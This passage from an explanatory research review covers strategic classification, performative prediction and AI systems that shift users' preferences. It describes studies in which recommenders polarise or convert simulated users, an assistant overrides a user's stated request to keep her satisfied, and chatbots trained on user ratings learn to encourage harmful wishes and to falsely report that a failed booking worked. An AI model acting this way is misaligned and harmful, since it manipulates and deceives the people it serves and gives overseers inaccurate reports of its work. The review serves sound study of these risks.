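Unlike the students in the lecture example, a loan applicant has something to gain from the forecast itself, and will want to know how the bank decides. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change their recorded features, which takes money or effort. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, and Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much money or effort.

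Their example is the number of books in a family's home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread in the attic. The game is a special case of performative prediction in which each person's calculation of costs and benefits determines the distribution map.

How easily Jury can find a good rule depends on the costs. Buying books is a simple case, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For a family of costs like this, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They tested their method on spam reviews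 from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and a partly wrong estimate of the costs, though they simulated the gaming with their model rather than observing how spammers reacted.

A loan example shows who loses under a rule that resists gaming. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 0.6. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each unit of score costs 5 to gain, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2. Applicants raise their scores through tricks that do not make them more likely to repay.

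If the bank sets its threshold at 0.6, everyone with a true score between 0.4 and 0.6 uses tricks to raise their score to 0.6 and gets a loan. The bank can prevent this by raising the threshold to 0.8. Only people with a true score of at least 0.6 then find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so the bank lends to exactly the people it wanted. But a qualified person with a true score of 0.7 has to spend 0.5 to pass, and someone at 0.6 has to spend 1, the whole value of the loan. If scores are evenly spread, applicants spend as much on tricks in total as before, but all of that spending now comes from qualified people.

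In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define "social burden" as the average cost to qualified people of passing. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher social burden. The bank can compromise with a threshold of 0.7. No qualified person then has to spend more than 0.5, but applicants with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6 also get loans. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually choose a rule between the two extremes, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

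The burden is also uneven if some people find it harder to raise their scores. Suppose a second group of applicants pays 10 for each unit of score and so can raise their scores by only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8, the bank rejects qualified members of this group whose true scores are between 0.6 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.7, it classifies this group correctly but accepts unqualified members of the first group. At 0.75, it makes both mistakes. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, a 2018 paper, shows that the errors in such a game always favour the group with the lower costs.

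Milli and colleagues illustrated the effect with 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the threshold therefore added more to the burden on creditworthy black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers, even if gaining a point was equally hard for everyone. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the difficulty of raising a score is an assumption, and the data do not show how many borrowers manipulated their scores.

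Banks and credit agencies could instead keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot about a rule from its decisions. Secrecy also gives an advantage to people with inside knowledge.

### Rewarding work instead of gaming

The loan example assumed that a higher score never meant a better borrower. In practice, some people raise their scores by paying off debts. A rule that discouraged all changes would also discourage people from paying off debts.

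In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a rule can steer people toward useful effort. In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark but not how the student earned them. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework mark alone.

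Cheating is the faster way to raise either mark alone. But to match what one hour of studying does for both marks, a student would have to spend 40 minutes cheating and 40 minutes copying, or 80 minutes in all. A teacher who gives the two marks equal weight therefore makes studying the best use of the student's time, whereas a grade based only on the test would reward cheating. If marks rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds will favor studying.

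If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, a student could match it with 40 minutes of cheating and copying, and no choice of weights would make them study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general result for rules under which higher marks never lead to a worse result for the student. If people can replace the desired effort with less of some other effort without lowering any mark, no such rule can make them choose the desired effort. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the marks can.

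This suggests that evaluators can counter gaming by adding a second measure that the same honest work would improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site. It can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both its ratings and its visitor numbers. The remedy depends on both the evaluator and the people being evaluated knowing how effort affects scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, a 2025 follow-up, extends the problem to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who do not fully understand the rule or what their own actions will change.

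Evaluators need to know whether the behaviour they reward causes the quality they want or is only correlated with it. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) consider a company that prefers job applicants who have contributed to open-source software. Contributing might make people better programmers, or better programmers might contribute more. Past data could show the same correlation either way. In the first case, the company's preference encourages applicants to improve. In the second, it encourages them to contribute without becoming better programmers.

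They define improvement as the average change in true quality, such as programming skill, caused by people's responses to the rule. If this change is positive, they say the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, they say it encourages gaming. They prove that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which. An institution can't avoid this difficulty by optimising a rule on records of past applicants, because it would need experiments or reliable knowledge from elsewhere.

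Using only features that cause quality isn't enough to prevent gaming, because whether people game a rule also depends on how hard each action is for them. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam still encourages people to learn if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule that uses only a non-causal feature also leads to real improvement.

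An average can hide different responses to the same rule, since the rule might lead some people to learn and others to cheat. The definition also classes a rule that makes people worse as one that encourages gaming, but in this report's terms that would be a harmful real change. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's account of a child-welfare risk score that counts a family's past use of public services. Families might avoid food aid to look less risky. They wouldn't be falsifying anything, but their children could be worse off.

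### People who do not behave like the model

Most of these results assume that people know the rule exactly and respond perfectly. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) showed that this assumption leads to predictions that often look wrong. If applicants all raised their scores just enough to reach the threshold, scores should spike there and be absent just below it. American lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for their best loan rates, but a 2003 set of credit scores has no jump there.

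This is evidence against perfect responses, not gaming in general. Applicants who raise their scores without hitting an exact target would leave a smooth distribution. Lenders also use different cut-offs and look at more than the score. Spikes do appear when someone knows the threshold and controls the result, as when New York teachers adjusted exam marks to lift pupils over the pass line. There is other evidence that people respond strategically, but they seldom do so this precisely.

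Small departures from perfect behaviour can also overturn the theory's conclusions. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no stable rule exists if any fraction of people, however small, do not respond. In the loan example, when everyone responds to a threshold of 0.8, nobody is left with a score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the bank sees no reason to lower the threshold. But if one applicant in a hundred does not respond, the bank finds a few people with scores of 0.7 who are all good borrowers, and it lowers the threshold to 0.6. Unqualified applicants then raise their scores to 0.6, and the bank has to raise the threshold again, so no threshold is stable.

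Their alternative is to assume that people respond to a slightly wrong idea of the rule, each with a different error. Some aim too high and some too low, so the population changes gradually as the threshold moves, and stable rules exist again. The bank's best threshold is also lower than it would be if everyone responded perfectly, so a bank that assumes perfect gaming will tend to set its threshold too high and make qualified people put in more effort than necessary to meet it.

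The basic theory also simplifies by assuming that deploying the same model always produces the same population, whatever came before. But students have habits, so next week's rate of skipping may depend partly on this week's. If it equals 0.1 + 0.5θ + 0.25 × (this week's rate), which is another case of the model that Tsoy and colleagues studied, the stable forecast is still 0.4. If the college switches from 0.4 to a forecast of 0 and keeps publishing it, the rate falls to 0.20 in the first week, 0.15 in the second and eventually about 0.13. A one-week trial would therefore underestimate both the effect on students and the college's reward for steering them.

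When the college measures its loss also matters. Tsoy and colleagues considered forecasters who update so quickly that they are judged on people who have not yet reacted. A forecaster who cares only about the current period does best by predicting the current rate, but one who plans for two periods will accept a worse forecast in the first to make people more predictable in the second. So planning further ahead can give a system a reason to steer people.

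Memory can also work against the forecaster. The forecast of 0 was optimal only because students kept believing it, and students who saw a fifth of the class missing every week might stop believing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe models in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust and so weaken the response. They also describe a proof that retraining can still converge when populations have memory, given a stronger condition on how sensitive people are. People who check a stable forecast will find it true, which is an advantage here that the basic theory leaves out.

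### Where the field stands

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) organises the field by how much a developer knows about the distribution map. A developer who can simulate people's reactions accurately can train a nearly optimal model before deploying anything. One who has only samples from past deployments must estimate the map, with some error, or use methods that need less information. Retraining can usually find a stable model quickly if people respond smoothly enough. Finding the optimal model usually requires exploring the whole map, and step-by-step methods are guaranteed to find that model only under much stronger assumptions.

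Kehrenberg and colleagues also caution against treating performative prediction as a new name for Goodhart's law. Parents who buy books to impress a school are an example of both. But drivers who crowd onto a road because an app showed it as quiet make the prediction wrong without trying to manipulate anything.

Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and concluded that practitioners still lacked a simple way to judge how serious the problem is in a given case. They propose sorting models by how strongly predictions affect outcomes and how much is at stake, to decide how much human or technical intervention each needs. They also report an unresolved disagreement about the aim. Some researchers welcome the influence of predictions when it improves outcomes, while others want to correct for it. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi, whose work they discuss, finds neither position satisfactory, because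 forecasters who steer people toward good outcomes may lose their credibility, and cancelling out every effect may mean giving up real benefits.

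## Theory: systems that can change what people want

Preference shift is harder to catch than gaming because it changes the standard by which people judge the result. A reader tricked by a misleading headline can still say that the article was disappointing, but the reader who came to love celebrity quarrels now judges articles by that new taste. A system that aims to satisfy people can raise its score by making them easier to satisfy, just as a college can make its students easier to predict by publishing a false forecast.

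*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

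*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's objectives gradually become part of what its users want. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), direct evidence of commercially motivated preference shaping is still limited, though experiments show that language models can shift people's opinions. The theory in this section concerns when a system would have a reason to shape preferences.

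### A decision process in which the judge can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of situations called states (S), a set of actions (A), a transition rule (T) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function (R) that scores each step. A policy (π) is a rule for choosing actions. The horizon (H) is the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

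Carroll and colleagues' **dynamic-reward Markov decision process**, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, θ. This includes anything about the person that affects how they would score the system's actions, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′) is the score a person in cognitive state θ would give to action a when it turns situation s into situation s′. The transition rule now allows an action to change the person's cognitive state as well as the situation.

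A person in one cognitive state can also score what happens to them in another. For example, they can judge whether to have a fourth drink tonight while sober or after three drinks. An ordinary MDP gives each step one score, but a DR-MDP gives it one from every cognitive state the person could reach, and these scores may conflict. If no policy is best according to all of them, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which scores count.

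Carroll and colleagues prove that, once someone has chosen an objective, the problem can always be turned back into an ordinary MDP by treating θ as one more part of the situation. However, this doesn't help anyone choose the objective.

A cognitive state includes more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about them at the time, and current methods don't separate preferences from hunger, bias and false beliefs. So if someone stops ordering a dish after learning that it contains nuts, θ may change in the model even though their tastes are the same.

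### The conspiracy example

Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores depend on which state he is in:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

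Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Converted Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he recovers.

Suppose the system's objective is real-time reward, the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, as it happens. Natural Bob gives the first piece of conspiracy content −100. He is converted Bob by the next step and gives each later piece 100. Over H steps, showing conspiracy content every time earns −100 + 100 × (H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10 × H.

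| Horizon | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this result because, if the numbers are right, converted Bob gets so much out of his new interest that it outweighs one bad step. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes that a life's value is the sum of its moments and that scores from different selves are on the same scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

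Another of their examples shows why the scale matters. A person in their usual state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, they give 25 and 20, so both selves would rather be left alone. Three steps of leaving the person alone earn 15, but two steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximising real-time reward therefore leads to a policy that both selves oppose, because the influenced self gives higher scores to everything.

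Natural Bob can't reliably protect himself by exaggerating. If he lowered his score from −100 to −10,000, influence would no longer be worthwhile over ten steps. But converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

### Serving the preferences people start with

One apparent remedy, called initial reward, is to record people's preferences at the start and use them to score everything that follows. A system with this objective scores no higher for making Bob enjoy conspiracy theories, because only his original preferences count.

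Carroll and colleagues show that such a system can still change people, using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he dislikes the life.

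The best policy under Derek's initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though every step scores −10 under the preferences he has once he is a poet. In similar examples, the later self can be made arbitrarily miserable without changing the policy. The assistant is not rewarded for changing Derek's preferences, but living the life he wanted changes them anyway.

Each objective works in the case where the other fails. Real-time reward would have left Derek alone, and initial reward would have left Bob alone.

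Optimizing for initial reward can also trap people in the preferences they started with. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracies and would convert him again if he recovered. Updating its record of his preferences from time to time might not help, since Bob would ask for more conspiracies while he believed in them. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have come to question them.

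### Influence incentives and planning ahead

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on how they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with an inaction policy, π<sub>noop</sub>, under which the system never acts. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths θ could take. An objective has an **influence incentive** if every one of its best policies influences the person.

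Under this definition, a system can have an influence incentive without aiming to change anyone, so the assistant that makes Derek a poet has one. The definition also covers both good and bad influence. A maths tutor, for example, has an influence incentive if the only way to get the best results is to make pupils enjoy maths.

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, real-time reward creates an influence incentive if the system plans far enough ahead. The theorem covers cases with two cognitive states, a finite number of situations, actions whose results are certain, and a change that can't be reversed. The long-run average score must also be higher after the change than it could be without it.

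The proof works because changing the person causes the system a one-time loss but a gain at every later step. Suppose a feed loses 50 clicks while getting a reader to love celebrity quarrels, and then gains half a click a day. It recovers the loss after 100 days, or after 5,000 days if the gain is only a hundredth of a click a day. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops, but the same trade-off makes converting him worthwhile for the system.

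Building systems that plan only a short way ahead rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late. Bob, for example, is safe from a system that plans only two steps ahead. But a short horizon can also keep a system from accounting for the downsides of influence, as clickbait shows.

Suppose a reader who trusts the feed clicks twice a day on ordinary news and three times a day on clickbait. After one day of clickbait, the reader loses trust and clicks only once a day, whatever the feed shows. A system that plans for one day chooses clickbait. A system that plans for two days starts with news, because news followed by clickbait gets five clicks, while starting with clickbait gets four. If it makes a new two-day plan every morning, it will keep postponing the clickbait and show news every day.

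According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans further ahead may also learn to build a compulsive habit that takes weeks to form. No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. In one example Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that picks each video to maximise the predicted watch time of the whole session, as YouTube did in 2016. The length of a session depends partly on what the system recommends later, so each time engineers retrain it on recent sessions, its predictions reflect its own later recommendations. If those predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy that a system with a long horizon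 would choose, even though the recommender seems short-sighted because it chooses one video at a time. Real recommenders have imperfect predictions and extra rules, such as ones that add variety, and Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much these weaken the effect.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Since changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ mainly in whose scores they use. Six resemble objectives in earlier work, and two are their own.

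| Objective | Whose preferences count | Why it is attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment scores that moment | The person living through a moment judges it | It converts Bob |
| Final reward | The last self scores everything | People often judge better in hindsight | It rewards winning over the final judge by any means |
| Initial reward | The first self scores everything | The system seems to gain nothing by changing anyone | It can trap people in old preferences, and it makes Derek an unhappy poet |
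| Natural shifts reward | The selves that would have existed without the system | People can grow, and manufactured tastes don't count | It still makes Derek a poet, and it can't help people grow in ways they wouldn't have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but only policies that leave preferences on their natural course are allowed | It rules out influence altogether | It often allows only inaction, and it rules out teaching that changes what people value |
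| Myopic reward | The present self scores the next step alone | The system can't plan to profit from a later change | It chooses clickbait, and it can't carry out useful long-term plans |
| Privileged reward | One chosen self, such as a fully informed version of the person | It works if the choice is right | Someone has to make that choice, and serving the chosen self can still change the person |
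| ParetoUD | Every self the person could reach has a veto | No self ends up worse off than under inaction | It often allows only inaction |

Optimizing final reward is even riskier for Bob than optimizing real-time reward. With a horizon of just one step, converting him earns 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, because Bob gives the score after he has been converted.

Existing systems match these objectives only roughly. Recommenders that plan over many steps usually count clicks as they happen, which resembles real-time reward. Most recommenders in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote were closer to myopic reward. For chatbots trained on human ratings, the match depends on what counts as a step. If each answer is a step, the objective is myopic. If each word is a step, it resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered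 or persuaded them. These comparisons rest on strong assumptions, such as that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from its data and that people in the same state would change in the same way.

### Unambiguous desirability

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It begins with a test called **unambiguous desirability**, which a policy π passes if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ the person could reach.

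EU<sub>θ</sub> is the total score that the person would expect to give a policy if they judged everything from cognitive state θ. To pass the test, a policy must score at least as high as inaction from every possible cognitive state. ParetoUD then discards any passing policy if another passing policy scores higher from at least one state and lower from none.

This can leave useful options. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would be glad of whichever career they chose, but all possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either one.

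For Bob, ParetoUD allows only inaction. Natural Bob's score drops by 110 each time the system shows him conspiracies instead of doing nothing, so he vetoes every policy that includes them. Carroll and colleagues found that inaction was also the only permitted policy for Derek.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD as so conservative that it would often recommend inaction, which they attribute to inaction always passing the test. But inaction also passes in Taylor's case, where ParetoUD rejects it for a better option. The more basic problem is that every self the person could reach has a veto, including those that only manipulation could produce. Suppose the system could also show Bob an accurate article that natural Bob would value and converted Bob would hate. ParetoUD would forbid the article even if the system had never converted Bob and never would.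 A system with more ways of changing people therefore faces more possible selves that can block it from doing anything useful.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is restrictive. They say that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, its developers might reconsider whether to build it.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once energised, she gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same scores and state transitions as Bob, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. An objective based only on the scores and transitions can't treat the two cases differently. A fuller description might include the difference, but Carroll and colleagues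 doubt that developers could collect everything relevant in practice.

Philosophers have faced the same problem with human choices. Parfit considered whether people could evaluate their lives as a whole, from no point in time, but rejected this as impractical because people always judge from some point in time. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that people have no firm basis for making a life-changing decision rationally, because the decision changes the values they would use to judge it. Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Carroll and colleagues find this promising but doubt that it settles how to choose the weights. If people revise the weights at every decision, even sensible weights could lead to inconsistent plans.

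A related debate concerns nudges, which are changes an institution makes to how it presents options in order to steer people towards one of them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses a worry that Sunstein later raised with the philosopher L. A. Paul. If a nudge changes someone's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because their values changed, as Converted Bob would approve of his conversion.

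Pettigrew's answer, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, is to require that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. This protects Bob, and unambiguous desirability extends the idea to policies with many steps. The requirement might also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, since she doesn't want a nudge while she is tired. But Pettigrew distinguishes what people value at the moment from an overall judgement that also gives weight to what they value at other times. Diana might be too tired to want a workout and still agree that the trainer should push her.

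People's approval of a change in their preferences, before and after it happens, may not be all that matters. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew observed that philosophers had discussed at length how changing preferences affect rational choice, but had hardly considered how they affect autonomy.

#### Limiting influence

Kanwal and Tran propose to limit how much a system may change people, without first settling which self is right. Their rule, called **bounded influence**, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy. At each step t, the gap between the two is:

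Δ(t) = distance between expected θ with the system and expected θ under the baseline

The total of these gaps must not exceed a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a maximum, δ<sub>max</sub>. Kanwal and Tran add four constraints. A system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values, making changes that people would later reject, or making factual errors worse. It should also keep people's options open when what they want is uncertain.

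Bounded influence, unlike constrained real-time reward, allows some change in preferences. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit how fast preferences change. But they define Δ(t) as the whole gap between a person's preferences at time t and the baseline, so the maximum limits how far preferences can move from the baseline and lets them move that far in one step.

Adding up the gaps also penalises lasting changes. Suppose a reader's interest in celebrity quarrels would stay at 2 on a scale of 10 without the feed, and the limit on the sum of weekly gaps over a year is 20. A feed that raises the interest to 2.5 for the whole year produces a sum of 0.5 × 52 = 26, which is over the limit. A feed that raises it to 3 for ten weeks, after which it falls back to 2, produces a sum of only 10. The same rule would penalise a tutor for giving a pupil a small but lasting love of reading.

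The rule can also miss influence because it uses averages. If a system is equally likely to push a person's political views one point to the left or right, the expected position doesn't change and the formula may show no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of all possible paths.

#### The baseline is also a choice

Any limit of this kind depends on its baseline. Researchers who study social media have compared ranked feeds with feeds in date order, other ranking systems, random recommendations and no platform at all. The same feed could look harmless or harmful depending on the comparison. Carroll and colleagues had to make a similar choice in their clickbait example. They treated ordinary news as the inaction policy, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

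No intervention may also be the wrong baseline. People use therapy chatbots and educational software partly because they want to change. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately encourage values such as fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke. They suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention fails where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A system that preserved people's existing hopes would not help someone who had lowered theirs to fit hard circumstances.

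But if a company can choose its own baseline, it can make almost any influence look small. A feed that increases compulsive use might barely differ from a competitor's feed that does the same. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to justify the baseline as well as the size of the budget.

#### Judging how a change happens

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes counts against initial reward, which can stop Charlie from questioning his habits of thought.

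One way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones is to look at how the change happens instead of what the person ends up wanting. If someone asks a music app to help them learn to enjoy opera, knows what it is doing and can stop at any time, the change seems legitimate. If an app secretly uses another person's loneliness to get them hooked on opera, the change doesn't seem legitimate, even though both people end up with the same taste. If the system tricks Bob and the trainer is open with Diana, this would also explain why Bob's case seems worse.

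Many feeds are somewhere in between. Nobody forces readers to open the feed each morning, but they never asked for a taste for celebrity quarrels and may not notice it developing. Their consent at the start doesn't settle the matter, because people can freely begin something without knowing how it will change them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift while an AI system is learning from them. The system should perhaps ignore the shift if they have stopped considering all the information, but it should give their later answers more weight if they have worked out what they think. The pattern of answers could be the same in both cases, so developers have to find out why the answers changed.

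## Simulations and trained AI models

An objective can reward a system for changing or exploiting people even if training never leads it to do so. To test whether training produces such behaviour, researchers can train a system on responses from a program that simulates users, then examine what the system has learned to do.

If a system learns to manipulate simulated users, this shows that ordinary training can find the strategy that theory predicts, provided people respond as the simulated users do. It isn't evidence that people do respond that way, because the researchers chose how the simulated users respond. An advantage of simulations over studies of real feeds is that researchers can read a simulated user's preferences directly, so they can tell whether a recommender served those preferences better or changed them.

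### Three early simulations

One remedy for a system's influence on its surroundings is to build it to pursue only immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether such a system could still learn to give up immediate reward to change its surroundings for later gain. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point, so a program that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training counted only the current round's reward, so the program should have learned to defect.

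With ordinary training, the short horizon kept the program from pursuing delayed points. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate collected the delayed points, scored better and were copied more often, even though none of them planned ahead. A developer could therefore set a short horizon and still get long-term behaviour from a part of the training meant only to tune the system.

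Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing users an article always raises their interest in its topic, and users return more often if they like the top article. A small neural network predicts what each user will click. Population-based training improved the network's accuracy faster, but it also made the users change faster and their interests drift further from where they began. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that weak predictors couldn't learn to improve their accuracy by changing the audience.

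Krueger and colleagues deliberately built the drift into their simulated users. They found that changing the training method, while keeping the same measure of success, made the recommender cause more drift. As a remedy, they tried moving each copy to a different environment at every step so that it wouldn't be there to benefit from the later effects of its own actions. This largely worked in the small tests but not in the news service.

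*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a recommender that does plan ahead. It offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Being shown articles from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75 per cent.

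Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from this user if nothing changed. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the limit, a recommender that showed those first would get 0.8 clicks from them and 16.5 from the remaining 22 articles, or about 17 in total.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on five kinds of user with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action. For left-wing users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the session, apparently to identify the kind of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although few users clicked on them. After that it showed left-wing articles, which the users had become keener on. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it showed centrist articles to centrists, whom it couldn't polarise. The same pattern appeared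 with users who weren't included in training.

A much simpler policy recommended ten articles at random and then kept recommending whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards, and Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training can produce a policy that polarises people even when a safer one would do about as well. The comparison is imperfect because ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, so the simple policy also polarised its users a little.

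In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict and limit, before deployment, the shifts a recommender would cause in users' preferences. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues say they chose this set-up so that a recommender that planned ahead would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

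They scored how much users would value the recommended items according to three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
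| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by driving users towards a single taste. By the standards users started with, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

The penalty gave the recommender credit for items that users would also have liked under the other two sets of preferences. It reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight drop. They trained the penalised recommender on the same measures they then used to judge it, so its high scores don't independently show that users would be better off.

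A real company can't look up its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. This model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's total across the three scores as 8.91, when the true total was 6.33. The method also requires an assumption about how people with given preferences choose between items.

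### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Developers have usually trained chatbots on the judgements of paid raters, but ratings from users are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what chatbots learn from user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and then collected new conversations.

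| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as giving in to an addiction | To encourage the user |
| Help with a booking, using a tool that always fails | Avoiding any mention of the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something risky | The good experience that followed if the user went ahead | To leave out the risks and push the user towards it |
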